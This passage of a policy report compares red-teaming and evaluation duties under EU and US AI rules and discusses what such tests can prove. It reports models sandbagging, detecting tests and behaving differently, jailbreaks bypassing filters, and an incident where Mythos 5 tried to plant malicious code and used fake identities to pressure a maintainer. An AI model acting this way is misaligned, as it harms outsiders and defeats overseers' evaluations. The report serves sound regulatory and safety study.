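A president can create a licence requirement only under a law passed by Congress, and according to Just Security, Order 14409 invokes no specific statute. Courts would therefore probably block any attempt to enforce the 30-day review as a legal duty.

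The letter to Anthropic was based on a different legal authority, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the regulations under it. It therefore did not strictly breach section 3(c), which only bars reading section 3 as a source of licensing power and does not limit Commerce's other powers. The Center for American Progress nevertheless calls the letter a "stark contradiction" of the order.

Under the export regulations, Commerce can require a licence for a particular export by writing to the company. The requirement applies at once, without public consultation. Officials had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but Rozenshtein describes the Anthropic case as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

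Using a chatbot probably does not count as an export. The export regulations treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. A model's weights are probably technology in this sense, so Commerce could restrict which Anthropic employees handle them. But ordinary users never receive the weights. They send a question to Anthropic's computers and get an answer back.

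Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that the Commerce Department's past positions weigh against treating such access as an export. In 2016 the department explained that merely potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories copy models through distillation. The essay compares this with compiled software, the form of a program that computers run. Engineers can laboriously reconstruct the original code from it, yet the regulations do not treat giving compiled software to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

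Rozenshtein considers the government's case more plausible. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which could include instructions for a cyberattack. On that theory, a dangerous answer is an export. The theory would justify blocking such answers, but a ban on all foreign use also requires showing that Anthropic's filters could not block them. And in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access to controlled technology under export law, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered such access.

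Another, simpler defect was that one provision the letter cited concerns military intelligence users from listed countries, including China and Russia, but the ban applied to foreigners from every country. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. Commerce lifted the restrictions about a week later, so the court may have little reason to decide the question.

Even if Commerce won in court, it would not gain general control over releases. Export law concerns foreigners, and Americans lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign. A developer that checked nationality could keep serving Americans under an identical order. De Mooy suggests that the government might have to invoke the Defense Production Act, which supported the 2023 reporting duties, to make companies take part in the reviews.

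Much of the government's influence does not depend on legal power. The order has no penalties, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn their clients in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that developers who do not take part may do worse when they seek federal contracts or a place among the trusted partners.

### The bills before Congress

Three bills would replace this arrangement with statutory duties. All would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to run evaluations of advanced models, and developers would have to obey its orders blocking dangerous ones. None was law in early December 2026. Hashim and colleagues compare what else they would require:

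| Bill | What it would make mandatory |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, in its revised version | The evaluation regime, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside AI companies, liability for harm that models unintentionally do to third parties, and limits on the growth of capabilities if the government sets them |

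Several states already regulate frontier developers. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, for example, require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. A federal draft of June 2026 could have overridden three such laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft in September would also have overridden state AI laws. The three December bills would leave stronger state laws in force.

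## What each framework requires in red-teaming

The AI Act requires red-teaming, which it calls adversarial testing, for the most capable models. President Biden's 2023 order required companies to report red-teaming results, and NIST recommends red-teaming to anyone who builds or uses generative AI. The term does not refer to the same activity in all three documents, so tests that satisfy one could be nearly worthless under another.

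### Capabilities, safeguards and ordinary faults

The term "red-teaming" comes from security, where a red team attacks its employer's network to find weaknesses before an intruder does. By October 2023, people in AI were using it more loosely. Axios' *What Biden's plan to rely on ethical hacking for AI safety leaves out* (2023) noted that it now included any programme that lets users look for prompts that produce bad outputs.

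Suppose a laboratory tests its new model on 200 hacking tasks. One team tests for **dangerous capabilities**, so it removes the model's safeguards and connects it to hacking tools. The model completes 90 tasks. Another team tests the **safeguards** on the version the laboratory plans to sell. When the testers ask directly for help, the model completes 4 tasks and refuses nearly all the rest. After two weeks of trying jailbreaks, they get it to complete 60.

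If the laboratory reported only the 4, it would badly mislead a regulator, because the model can do far more and its safeguards mostly stop people who don't try very hard.

None of these tests would reveal ordinary product faults, such as a chatbot that gives wrong advice about unemployment benefit or writes warmer job references for men. These faults harm people who use the product as intended, with no attacker involved.

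*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) examines whether red-teaming is concrete enough to base regulatory requirements on. That depends largely on whether a rule specifies what testers should look for and how hard they should try, and most of the rules below specify neither.

### The AI Act's rule for models

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The evaluation must include "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model" to identify and mitigate systemic risks. The Act does not define adversarial testing, but its *Annex XI* gives red-teaming as an example.

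The stated purpose narrows the duty. A search for rude answers or arithmetic mistakes would not fulfil it, because those are not systemic risks.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act does not specify when to test or who should do it. Recital 114 emphasizes testing before a model's first release and allows "internal or independent external testing" as appropriate. A provider can therefore comply with the Act using only its own staff, though it may have to explain why internal testing was appropriate.

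Annex XI of the EU AI Act requires providers to describe their evaluation methods, results and adversarial testing arrangements in detail in technical documentation, which the AI Office can request. Officials must keep trade secrets in this documentation confidential, and Article 55 gives the public no right to see it.

### What signatories of the Code accept

Appendix 3 to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is far more specific. It applies to the full risk assessment that signatories of the Code of Practice carry out before releasing a model. Red-teaming is one of several methods they can use, along with benchmarks, simulations and human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a task. Some of the testing must be open-ended, so that testers might find behaviour nobody thought to look for.

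Much of the appendix concerns elicitation, the work of getting a model to show everything it can do. Signatories must match the skill of the people who might misuse the model. If their risk scenario involves criminals who would fine-tune the model and connect it to hacking software, the testers must do both. Signatories must also test the model with the kinds of tools customers are likely to give it, and reduce the risk of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

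Signatories must also test their safeguards, including against jailbreaks and fine-tuning. They must test a filter more thoroughly the more a release decision depends on it. Their report to the AI Office compares the risk with safeguards to the risk from the fully elicited model. In the hacking example, the laboratory would have to disclose both the 60 and the 90.

The testers need technical skill and knowledge of the particular risk. A PhD, three years' relevant work or having developed a widely used evaluation method would each indicate enough expertise. The provider must give them adequate access, which can include the version with the fewest safeguards and the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). They also need enough computing power for long and repeated tests, and enough time. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks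 and methods.

Signatories must also bring in independent outside evaluators, which the Act itself does not strictly require. "Independent" means the evaluator does not depend on the provider financially or in its operations or management. The definition doesn't forbid payment, but a small testing firm that earned most of its income from one laboratory would presumably not qualify. The provider may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs and outputs without their permission.

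Under one of the two exceptions, a provider can do without outsiders if it searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still finds nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. However, the provider itself judges who is qualified.

The other exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and must not raise any materially different risk scenario. The reference model need not have gone through the Code's risk assessment if it was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025 and there is no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. This exception matters little to frontier laboratories, because their new models normally score higher than their old ones.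 It could save a lot of work for companies that release cheaper versions of existing models.

The Code also uses "red-teaming" in its original security sense. Signatories must frequently red-team the defences of their own networks and premises, because a thief who copies a model's weights can remove its safeguards.

### Attacks on high-risk systems and image generators

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must guard against tampered training data, inputs designed to make the model fail, and attacks that extract confidential information. The article does not mention red-teaming, but the software firm could hardly know whether its CV-ranking tool meets these requirements without attacking it, so some red-teaming is probably necessary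 in practice.

Article 15 deals with errors and faults in a separate paragraph. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) draws a similar distinction between adversarial robustness and non-adversarial robustness, which often concerns data unlike the model's training data. An applicant who hides instructions to the model in a CV is attacking the tool. The tool may also wrongly rank an applicant who is not attacking it but whose degree is from a country that rarely appears in the training data. The firm has to prepare for both, and a red team made up only of hackers would probably miss the non-adversarial errors.

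Under the Omnibus, a high-risk system that meets the conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a general law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. This saves firms from doing the same work twice, but checks designed for software in general could miss attacks specific to language models.

Providers of image generators have had a more urgent reason to test their filters since 2 December 2026, when the bans on child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images took effect. A provider that has never tried to get around its own filters would struggle to show that they are adequate.

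A red-teaming test that gets a system to generate child sexual abuse material creates that material, which is normally a crime. Recital 13 of the EU's Omnibus addresses this. The ban does not apply where national law provides a "without right" defence, and the recital gives red-teaming to check compliance with the ban as an example of legitimate use. A test that is lawful in one member state could therefore be a crime in another. A provider without a clear defence can still check whether its system refuses such requests before generating anything. Intimate images of adults are easier to test for, because a volunteer can give explicit consent.

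### The American definition, and a duty to report tests

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Its examples of flaws include discriminatory outputs, undesirable behaviour and potential misuse. The definition therefore covers capabilities, safeguards and ordinary faults. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy noted that this is broader than the usual security meaning of the term and does not necessarily require testers to attack anything.

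The order's reporting duty was much narrower than its definition. It told NIST to write red-teaming guidelines within 270 days. Until then, companies had to report any red-teaming they had done on four subjects:

- how far the model made it easier for non-state groups to develop, acquire or use biological weapons;
- finding software vulnerabilities and developing ways to exploit them;
- using software or tools to influence real or virtual events;
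- the possibility that the model could replicate or spread itself.

These are all dangerous capabilities. The interim duty covered only tests "that the company has conducted", so a company that had run no tests had nothing to report. In that respect the duty was weaker than Article 55, which requires the testing itself.

The duty ended with the order in January 2025. NIST's glossary entry for *artificial intelligence red-teaming* keeps the first sentence of the definition but omits the examples of flaws.

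### NIST's suggestions and the rules for agencies

The Generative AI Profile treats red-teaming as a way to find harmful behaviour and put safeguards under stress. NIST describes four types, according to who does the testing:

- **General public:** ordinary users, who bring varied experience and work best in large groups.
- **Experts:** specialists in a field such as medicine or cybersecurity.
- **Combined:** both groups, with experts checking or improving the prompts that the public writes.
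- **Human and AI:** people working with a generative model, which can cost less than using people alone.

The state benefits agency with the chatbot might start with red-teamers from the general public, because people who have recently claimed benefits know which questions confuse claimants, and a hacker probably does not. The laboratory would need experts to find out whether its model can help someone make a pathogen.

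The Profile's suggested actions include red-teaming for leaks of personal data, for hidden instructions that take over a system, and for help with attacks on other systems. NIST also suggests checking that the people who run these exercises are not developing the same model. This is a weaker form of independence than the Code's, since a colleague from another department would qualify. NIST (2025) has since combined red-teaming with model testing and field testing in a pilot evaluation called ARIA.

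OMB's memo M-25-21 requires federal agencies to test high-impact AI systems before use, mainly to check that they work as expected in realistic conditions. An agency could comply without anyone trying to break the system. M-26-04 lets agencies ask suppliers about red-teaming for biased output, which is an ordinary product fault rather than a dangerous capability.

The Blueprint does not appear to use the term "red-teaming". It recommends realistic testing and independent evaluation, and it goes further than the AI Act on publication by recommending that the evaluation results be made public whenever possible.

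The cyber tests under Executive Order 14409 are benchmarks, which give every model the same tasks and produce a score that officials can compare with a threshold. Red-teamers instead change their approach as they learn how a model reacts, which helps them find unexpected behavior but makes models harder to compare. The order, as printed in the Federal Register, lets officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Since the tests are classified, a developer may learn that its model crossed the threshold without learning which tasks it completed.

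### One model from training to its first update

The laboratory plans to release a new model on 1 October 2027. It has signed the Code, and the model will exceed the EU's compute threshold.

During training in spring, the laboratory runs quick tests at points it chose in advance, such as each doubling of training compute. The Code requires these tests but exempts them from the standards of Appendix 3. In the United States, the laboratory may ask the government whether the unfinished model counts as a covered frontier model, but does not have to.

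In July the laboratory starts looking for outside evaluators. A public call takes 20 business days and testing takes at least another 20, so the process needs at least eight weeks, plus any time to analyse surprising results or fix broken filters. A laboratory that waited until September would probably have to delay the release or try to rely on the exception for failed searches. No US rule requires outside evaluators, although the laboratory can invite CAISI to test the model.

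In August and September, the laboratory's own staff and the outside testers test the model. The outside testers find a jailbreak that gets past the cyber filters about a third of the time. Article 55 requires the laboratory to mitigate the systemic risk this reveals. Under the Code, it must also reconsider whether the risk is acceptable and hold back the model if it is not. US policy invites the laboratory to give the government up to 30 days' access before selected partners get the model. Neither Order 14409 nor NIST's guidance requires it to fix the jailbreak, though Anthropic's experience with Fable 5 suggests that ignoring a warning from officials would be unwise.

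**On 1 October** the laboratory releases the model and sends its report to the AI Office. The report gives all the test results that matter for understanding the risks, explains how the testers elicited the model's abilities, and compares the model's scores with people's where possible. It includes the outside evaluators' own reports as far as confidentiality allows. If the laboratory had not used outside evaluators, it would have to justify that. It does not have to file a comparable report with the US federal government.

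**After the release**, the Code requires the laboratory to give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. The laboratory may not sue them or block their accounts over what they find or publish, as long as they follow rules such as not disrupting the service or misusing personal data. The laboratory can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days. Evaluators need this protection because probing a commercial model often breaks its terms of service. NIST also encourages testing after release, but its guidance cannot stop a company from suing a tester.

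**In February 2028** the laboratory wants to let the model run programs on users' computers and work longer on each question. Both changes could make it much better at hacking. If they materially change what the model can do, the laboratory must complete a new full assessment and update its report before customers get the new version. It can reuse earlier results that are still valid. Article 55 sets no timetable for retesting, so a provider that had not signed the Code could more easily argue that its old tests were enough. In the United States, NIST suggests checking that fine-tuning has not weakened a model's safeguards, but this is voluntary.

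### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Who tests | What for | When | Independence | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk (compulsory) | Systemic risks | Especially before first release | Internal or external, as appropriate | AI Office, on request |
| Code of Practice, Appendix 3 | Signatories with such models | Dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards | Before release and before major updates | Outside evaluators, with two exceptions | AI Office. The public sees a summary at most |
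| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems (compulsory, but red-teaming only implied) | Attacks, errors and faults | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Usually none required | Authorities. Customers learn the system's accuracy |
| Order 14110 (revoked) | Developers above the compute threshold, which had to report tests | Four dangerous capabilities, at first | Ongoing reports | None required | Federal government |
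| Generative AI Profile | Anyone who chooses to | Capabilities, safeguards and ordinary faults | Before and after release | People not developing the same model | The organisation decides |
| OMB M-25-21 | Federal agencies (compulsory for high-impact uses, but not as red-teaming) | Mainly whether the system works as expected | Before use | Independent review of the impact assessment | Mainly the agency |
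| Blueprint | Anyone who chooses to | Mainly ordinary faults and foreseeable misuse | Before and during use | Independent evaluation recommended | The public, whenever possible |
| Order 14409 | The government, if the developer takes part | Cyber capabilities | Before selected partners get access | Government officials decide | Government. Others "as appropriate" |

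## What red-teaming can show a regulator

One successful attack proves that a model can fail, but even a hundred unsuccessful attacks are much weaker evidence that it is safe, because the next attacker may have more skill, more time or a different idea. If a laboratory's testers found nothing serious, a regulator therefore also needs to know what they tested and how thoroughly.

### What 300 failed attacks prove

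Suppose the laboratory repairs the cyber filter that its outside testers got past a third of the time. The testers make 300 more attempts and the filter stops them all. If each attempt independently had a probability *p* of success, the chance of all 300 failing would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is 5 per cent when *p* is about 1 per cent. The laboratory can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 1 attempt in 100 would succeed. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so showing that fewer than 1 in 10,000 would succeed takes about 30,000 attempts with no successes.

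A failure rate of 1 per cent may be tolerable in a chatbot that recommends restaurants, but a safeguard that fails 1 per cent of the time gives little protection against a criminal who can keep trying. Over 100 independent attempts, the criminal would have a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once.

Even this calculation overstates what most red-teaming can show, because it assumes independent attempts that resemble the attacks the model will face. Three hundred variations on one trick provide evidence closer to that of one independent trial than of 300, and statistics can't correct for attacks that nobody tried. A red team's success rate also doesn't show how often ordinary users will encounter a failure, since most of them aren't looking for one.

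### Public exercises

The best-known public test took place at the DEF CON hacker convention in August 2023. *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023) describes it as the first public assessment of its kind. According to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, 2,244 people tested language models from eight developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The organisers matched tasks to principles from the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. For example, *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data* lists the task of getting a model to claim to be a licensed therapist under the principle of notice and explanation.

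According to ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses*, the organisers' report described many ways in which the models went wrong but did not claim to establish how common the failures were. The contest's format could hardly have established this, because contestants had only 50 minutes for 21 tasks (*Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*), or less than two and a half minutes for each if they tried them all. Someone with more time might have completed tasks that they could not.

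NIST's ARIA pilot, whose red-teaming took place in autumn 2024, was smaller but more informative, because it tested the same applications in three ways. Testers put a fixed set of prompts to each application, red-teamers attacked it, and other people used it normally. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organisations submitted seven applications. The tasks were harmless substitutes for serious risks. For example, getting a television guide to reveal a plot twist stood in for getting an application to leak private or dangerous information.

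NIST gives example risk scores for three of the applications, on a scale where 10 is the worst:

| Application | Fixed prompts | Red-teaming | Normal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications, since their tasks differed. But each method gave a different application its worst score, so a regulator who saw only the red-teaming results would have underestimated the risk of the other two. The meal planner's high score may reflect a narrow weakness, because the fixed prompts for it were eight questions about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July.

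The pilot also showed that failures can be hard to recognise. When NIST's annotators judged whether an application had broken its rules, they answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and could not decide 111 times. If reviewers struggle to judge plot spoilers and recipes, a count of "harmful manipulation" will depend heavily on which reviewers make the judgements.

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes two related exercises. In October 2024, organisers selected outside testers from the pilot's 30 highest scorers to attack office software from four developers. The testers also judged how useful NIST's Generative AI Profile was as a guide for such work. The paper gives no failure counts, so a regulator can copy the design but learn little about the software. Singapore's exercise in late 2024 tested for cultural bias across nine countries and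 languages, and produced data for new benchmarks, which other testers can rerun.

### Government tests of frontier models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for the British government. Its simulated attack on a company network has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, gaining full control of the network in 3 of 10 attempts.

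The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. This proved that it could do the task, which is what matters most for a dangerous capability, but ten attempts were far too few to show how often it would succeed. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 7 to 65 per cent.

A reassuring result can also go out of date as new models appear. In December 2025 the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* stated that no model in AISI's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour, but newer models did seven months later.

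### How much access outside evaluators get

The EU's Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels to make that word more precise:

| Level | What evaluators can do | What they learn about the model | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
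| AL1 | Send prompts and read answers, sometimes with filters off | A minimum | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Also retrain the model on their own data and see some of its internal calculations | A substantial amount | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Examine and change its internal workings fully | Comprehensive information | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

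Evaluators limited to prompts can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so they can easily miss a dangerous ability. Evaluators who can retrain the model can bring out abilities it doesn't normally show. But an evaluator with deeper access could leak trade secrets or misuse a model without safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think companies can mostly control these risks by keeping the model on their own computers and logging what evaluators do, as other industries do with auditors.

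A late-2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute covers eight companies, partly from their own survey answers.

| Company and model | Outside evaluators | Longest access before release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AISI and Apollo Research | About a week, according to Charnock and colleagues |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine, including AISI and the US government's CAISI | 2 to 3 weeks |
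| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Several, unnamed | 3 to 5 weeks |
| xAI, Grok-4 | Unnamed | More than 5 weeks |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | A Chinese state research academy | Not stated |
| Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba | None reported | – |

Only xAI clearly gave evaluators the Code's 20 business days, or four weeks, though all these models came out before the Commission could enforce the rules. OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai let evaluators use versions of their models without refusal training or filters, but even that counts as prompt-only access in Charnock and colleagues' scheme.

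Evaluators' freedom to report varied too. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI could review, and possibly redact, pre-release findings before evaluators published them. Google DeepMind's own experts rated the severity of outside evaluators' findings and wrote the reports. A regulator who reads only a company's summary can't tell what the evaluators would have emphasised.

### Results that depend on the budget

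Companies often count a task as solved if the model succeeds in any of several attempts. In the institute's related comparison of testing effort, Anthropic reports up to 5 attempts in a virology test, OpenAI 12 in some cyber tests and Google DeepMind 10 to 50. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of completing a hacking task each time:

| Attempts allowed | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
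| 1 | 10 per cent |
| 5 | 41 per cent |
| 12 | 72 per cent |
| 50 | 99 per cent |

The model is the same in every row. A company could get a reassuring figure by allowing fewer attempts, and a company with a large computing budget could make its model look more dangerous than a competitor's equally capable model.

The obvious remedy is to publish the number of attempts, the time, the tools and the computing budget with every score. This takes almost no extra work, but only three of the eight companies reported any of it. In September 2026, NIST published a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations, which may help organisations that want to combine several methods but doesn't oblige anyone to do so.

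### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76 to 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The newest model in each commercial family did best. The experiment did not measure whether models act differently when they recognise a test.

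There is some evidence that models act more safely when they suspect a test. *SayDo* (2026) describes robot-control tests in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the hazardous episodes where its written reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39 per cent of the other hazardous episodes. This is only a correlation, and the suspicion may not explain the difference, because the more obviously dangerous tasks may also look more like tests.

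The problem is more serious when a developer wants credit for an improvement. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges to see whether they would attack outsiders. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3 per cent. But the newer Anthropic models also suspected far more often that they were being tested for alignment, meaning whether they act as people intend. The researchers therefore couldn't tell how much of the fall came from better behaviour and how much from the models suspecting a test.

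Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks in 32 per cent of runs, but in 89 per cent it stated that its tool results were fabricated. It might be more careful if the targets appeared real.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more realistic test tried at OpenAI, in which a new model writes the next reply in real conversations with an older one. For misbehaviour whose frequency later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the test correctly predicted the direction of the change 84 per cent of the time. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts covers only some kinds of disallowed content. For those, the new test was right 92 per cent of the time and the usual prompts 54 per cent, barely better than chance.

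That should worry a regulator who relies on traditional tests to forecast everyday behaviour. The new method has weaknesses too. In its worst forecast for GPT-5.4, it predicted 1.7 cases of one kind of cheating per 100,000 replies, but the true figure was 35.2. OpenAI has applied it to only four releases. A sample of ordinary conversations will also contain few attempts to build a weapon, so Williams and colleagues keep the traditional tests for rare, severe harms. Outside evaluators can use public collections of conversations, though these gave weaker predictions.

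For the gravest risks, models may inevitably recognise some tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that a model can reasonably suspect a test when nobody yet gives models that task in real life. Li and colleagues recommend publishing a recognition score beside each safety result. Järviniemi and colleagues published such figures, so readers can see that the fall from 60 to 0.3 per cent is hard to interpret. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, adds that developers should specify which kind of awareness they measured.

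### Tests that affect outsiders

In July 2026, one of UK AISI's own tests became a security incident. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking challenge. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm. It had deliberately left internet access open and had no system for monitoring the runs live.

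UK AISI now requires a justification for internet access, and is adding live monitoring and a check that each task can be solved as intended. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open internet access is no longer standard in these tests. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has also scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour. In October AISI acknowledged that some of the security work was unfinished.

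A written ban on internet access isn't enough either. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which testers told Claude models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. However, cutting an agent off from the real internet gives it one more clue that it is in a test. AISI hopes finer network controls will keep its tests realistic.

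### A show of safety, or the best evidence available

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* (2024), Feffer and colleagues accept that red-teaming can be valuable, but argue that presenting it as an answer to every risk comes close to theatre. After the 2024 DEF CON convention, CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) still found it unclear how to do red-teaming and how much it makes systems safer. Kennedy and colleagues point to in-house teams that look mainly for the harms their employer has defined, and to lists of risks that are too general for a particular country or use.

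Kennedy and colleagues defend public exercises, which bring in people who know the places where a system will be used. Researchers at Humane Intelligence, which helped run the 2023 contest, are more modest, calling such events a useful barometer but no substitute for other measures, according to *What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety* (2024). Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, called its first trends report "the most robust public evidence from a government body so far" of how fast frontier AI is advancing. AISI also defends testing after its own incident, saying the purpose of testing is to uncover such behaviour before more capable models are in wide use.

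Red-teaming can find problems that technical documentation doesn't reveal, as its defenders argue. No one could have predicted the fake identities from reading Mythos 5's documentation. But critics are right that a rule requiring red-teaming without specifying the effort rewards the companies that test least, because a weak team finds fewer problems and its employer's report looks better.

### What an adequate report would contain

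"Extensive red-teaming found no serious issues" gives a regulator almost nothing to assess. For its repaired cyber filter, the laboratory could instead report:

| Subject | What the laboratory would state |
|---|---|
| Version | Whether it tested the model it is releasing, with which safeguards, and what has changed since |
| Failure | What counts as harmful help, who judged the answers, and how many they couldn't decide |
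| Testers | Their skills, their financial ties to the laboratory, and their level of access |
| Effort | Six people for 20 business days, 300 attempts, and the tools and computing budget |
| Coverage | The kinds of attack and the languages they tried, and those they did not |
| Result | No success in 300 attempts, so probably below 1 per cent for attacks like these |
| Recognition | How often the model suspected a test, and whether it behaved differently when it did |
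| Omissions | Anything the laboratory withheld from the testers or removed from their report |

Charnock and colleagues list sample sizes, coverage and confidence intervals among the information a company could give its outside evaluators. A regulator needs this information just as much, and the AI Office can already request it from providers of general-purpose models.

The regulator could then compare the testers' working time with that of the attackers. If the laboratory's risk scenario involves ten criminals working for three months, they would have about 600 working days. Six testers with 20 days each have 120, so the criminals could still find an attack that the testers missed.
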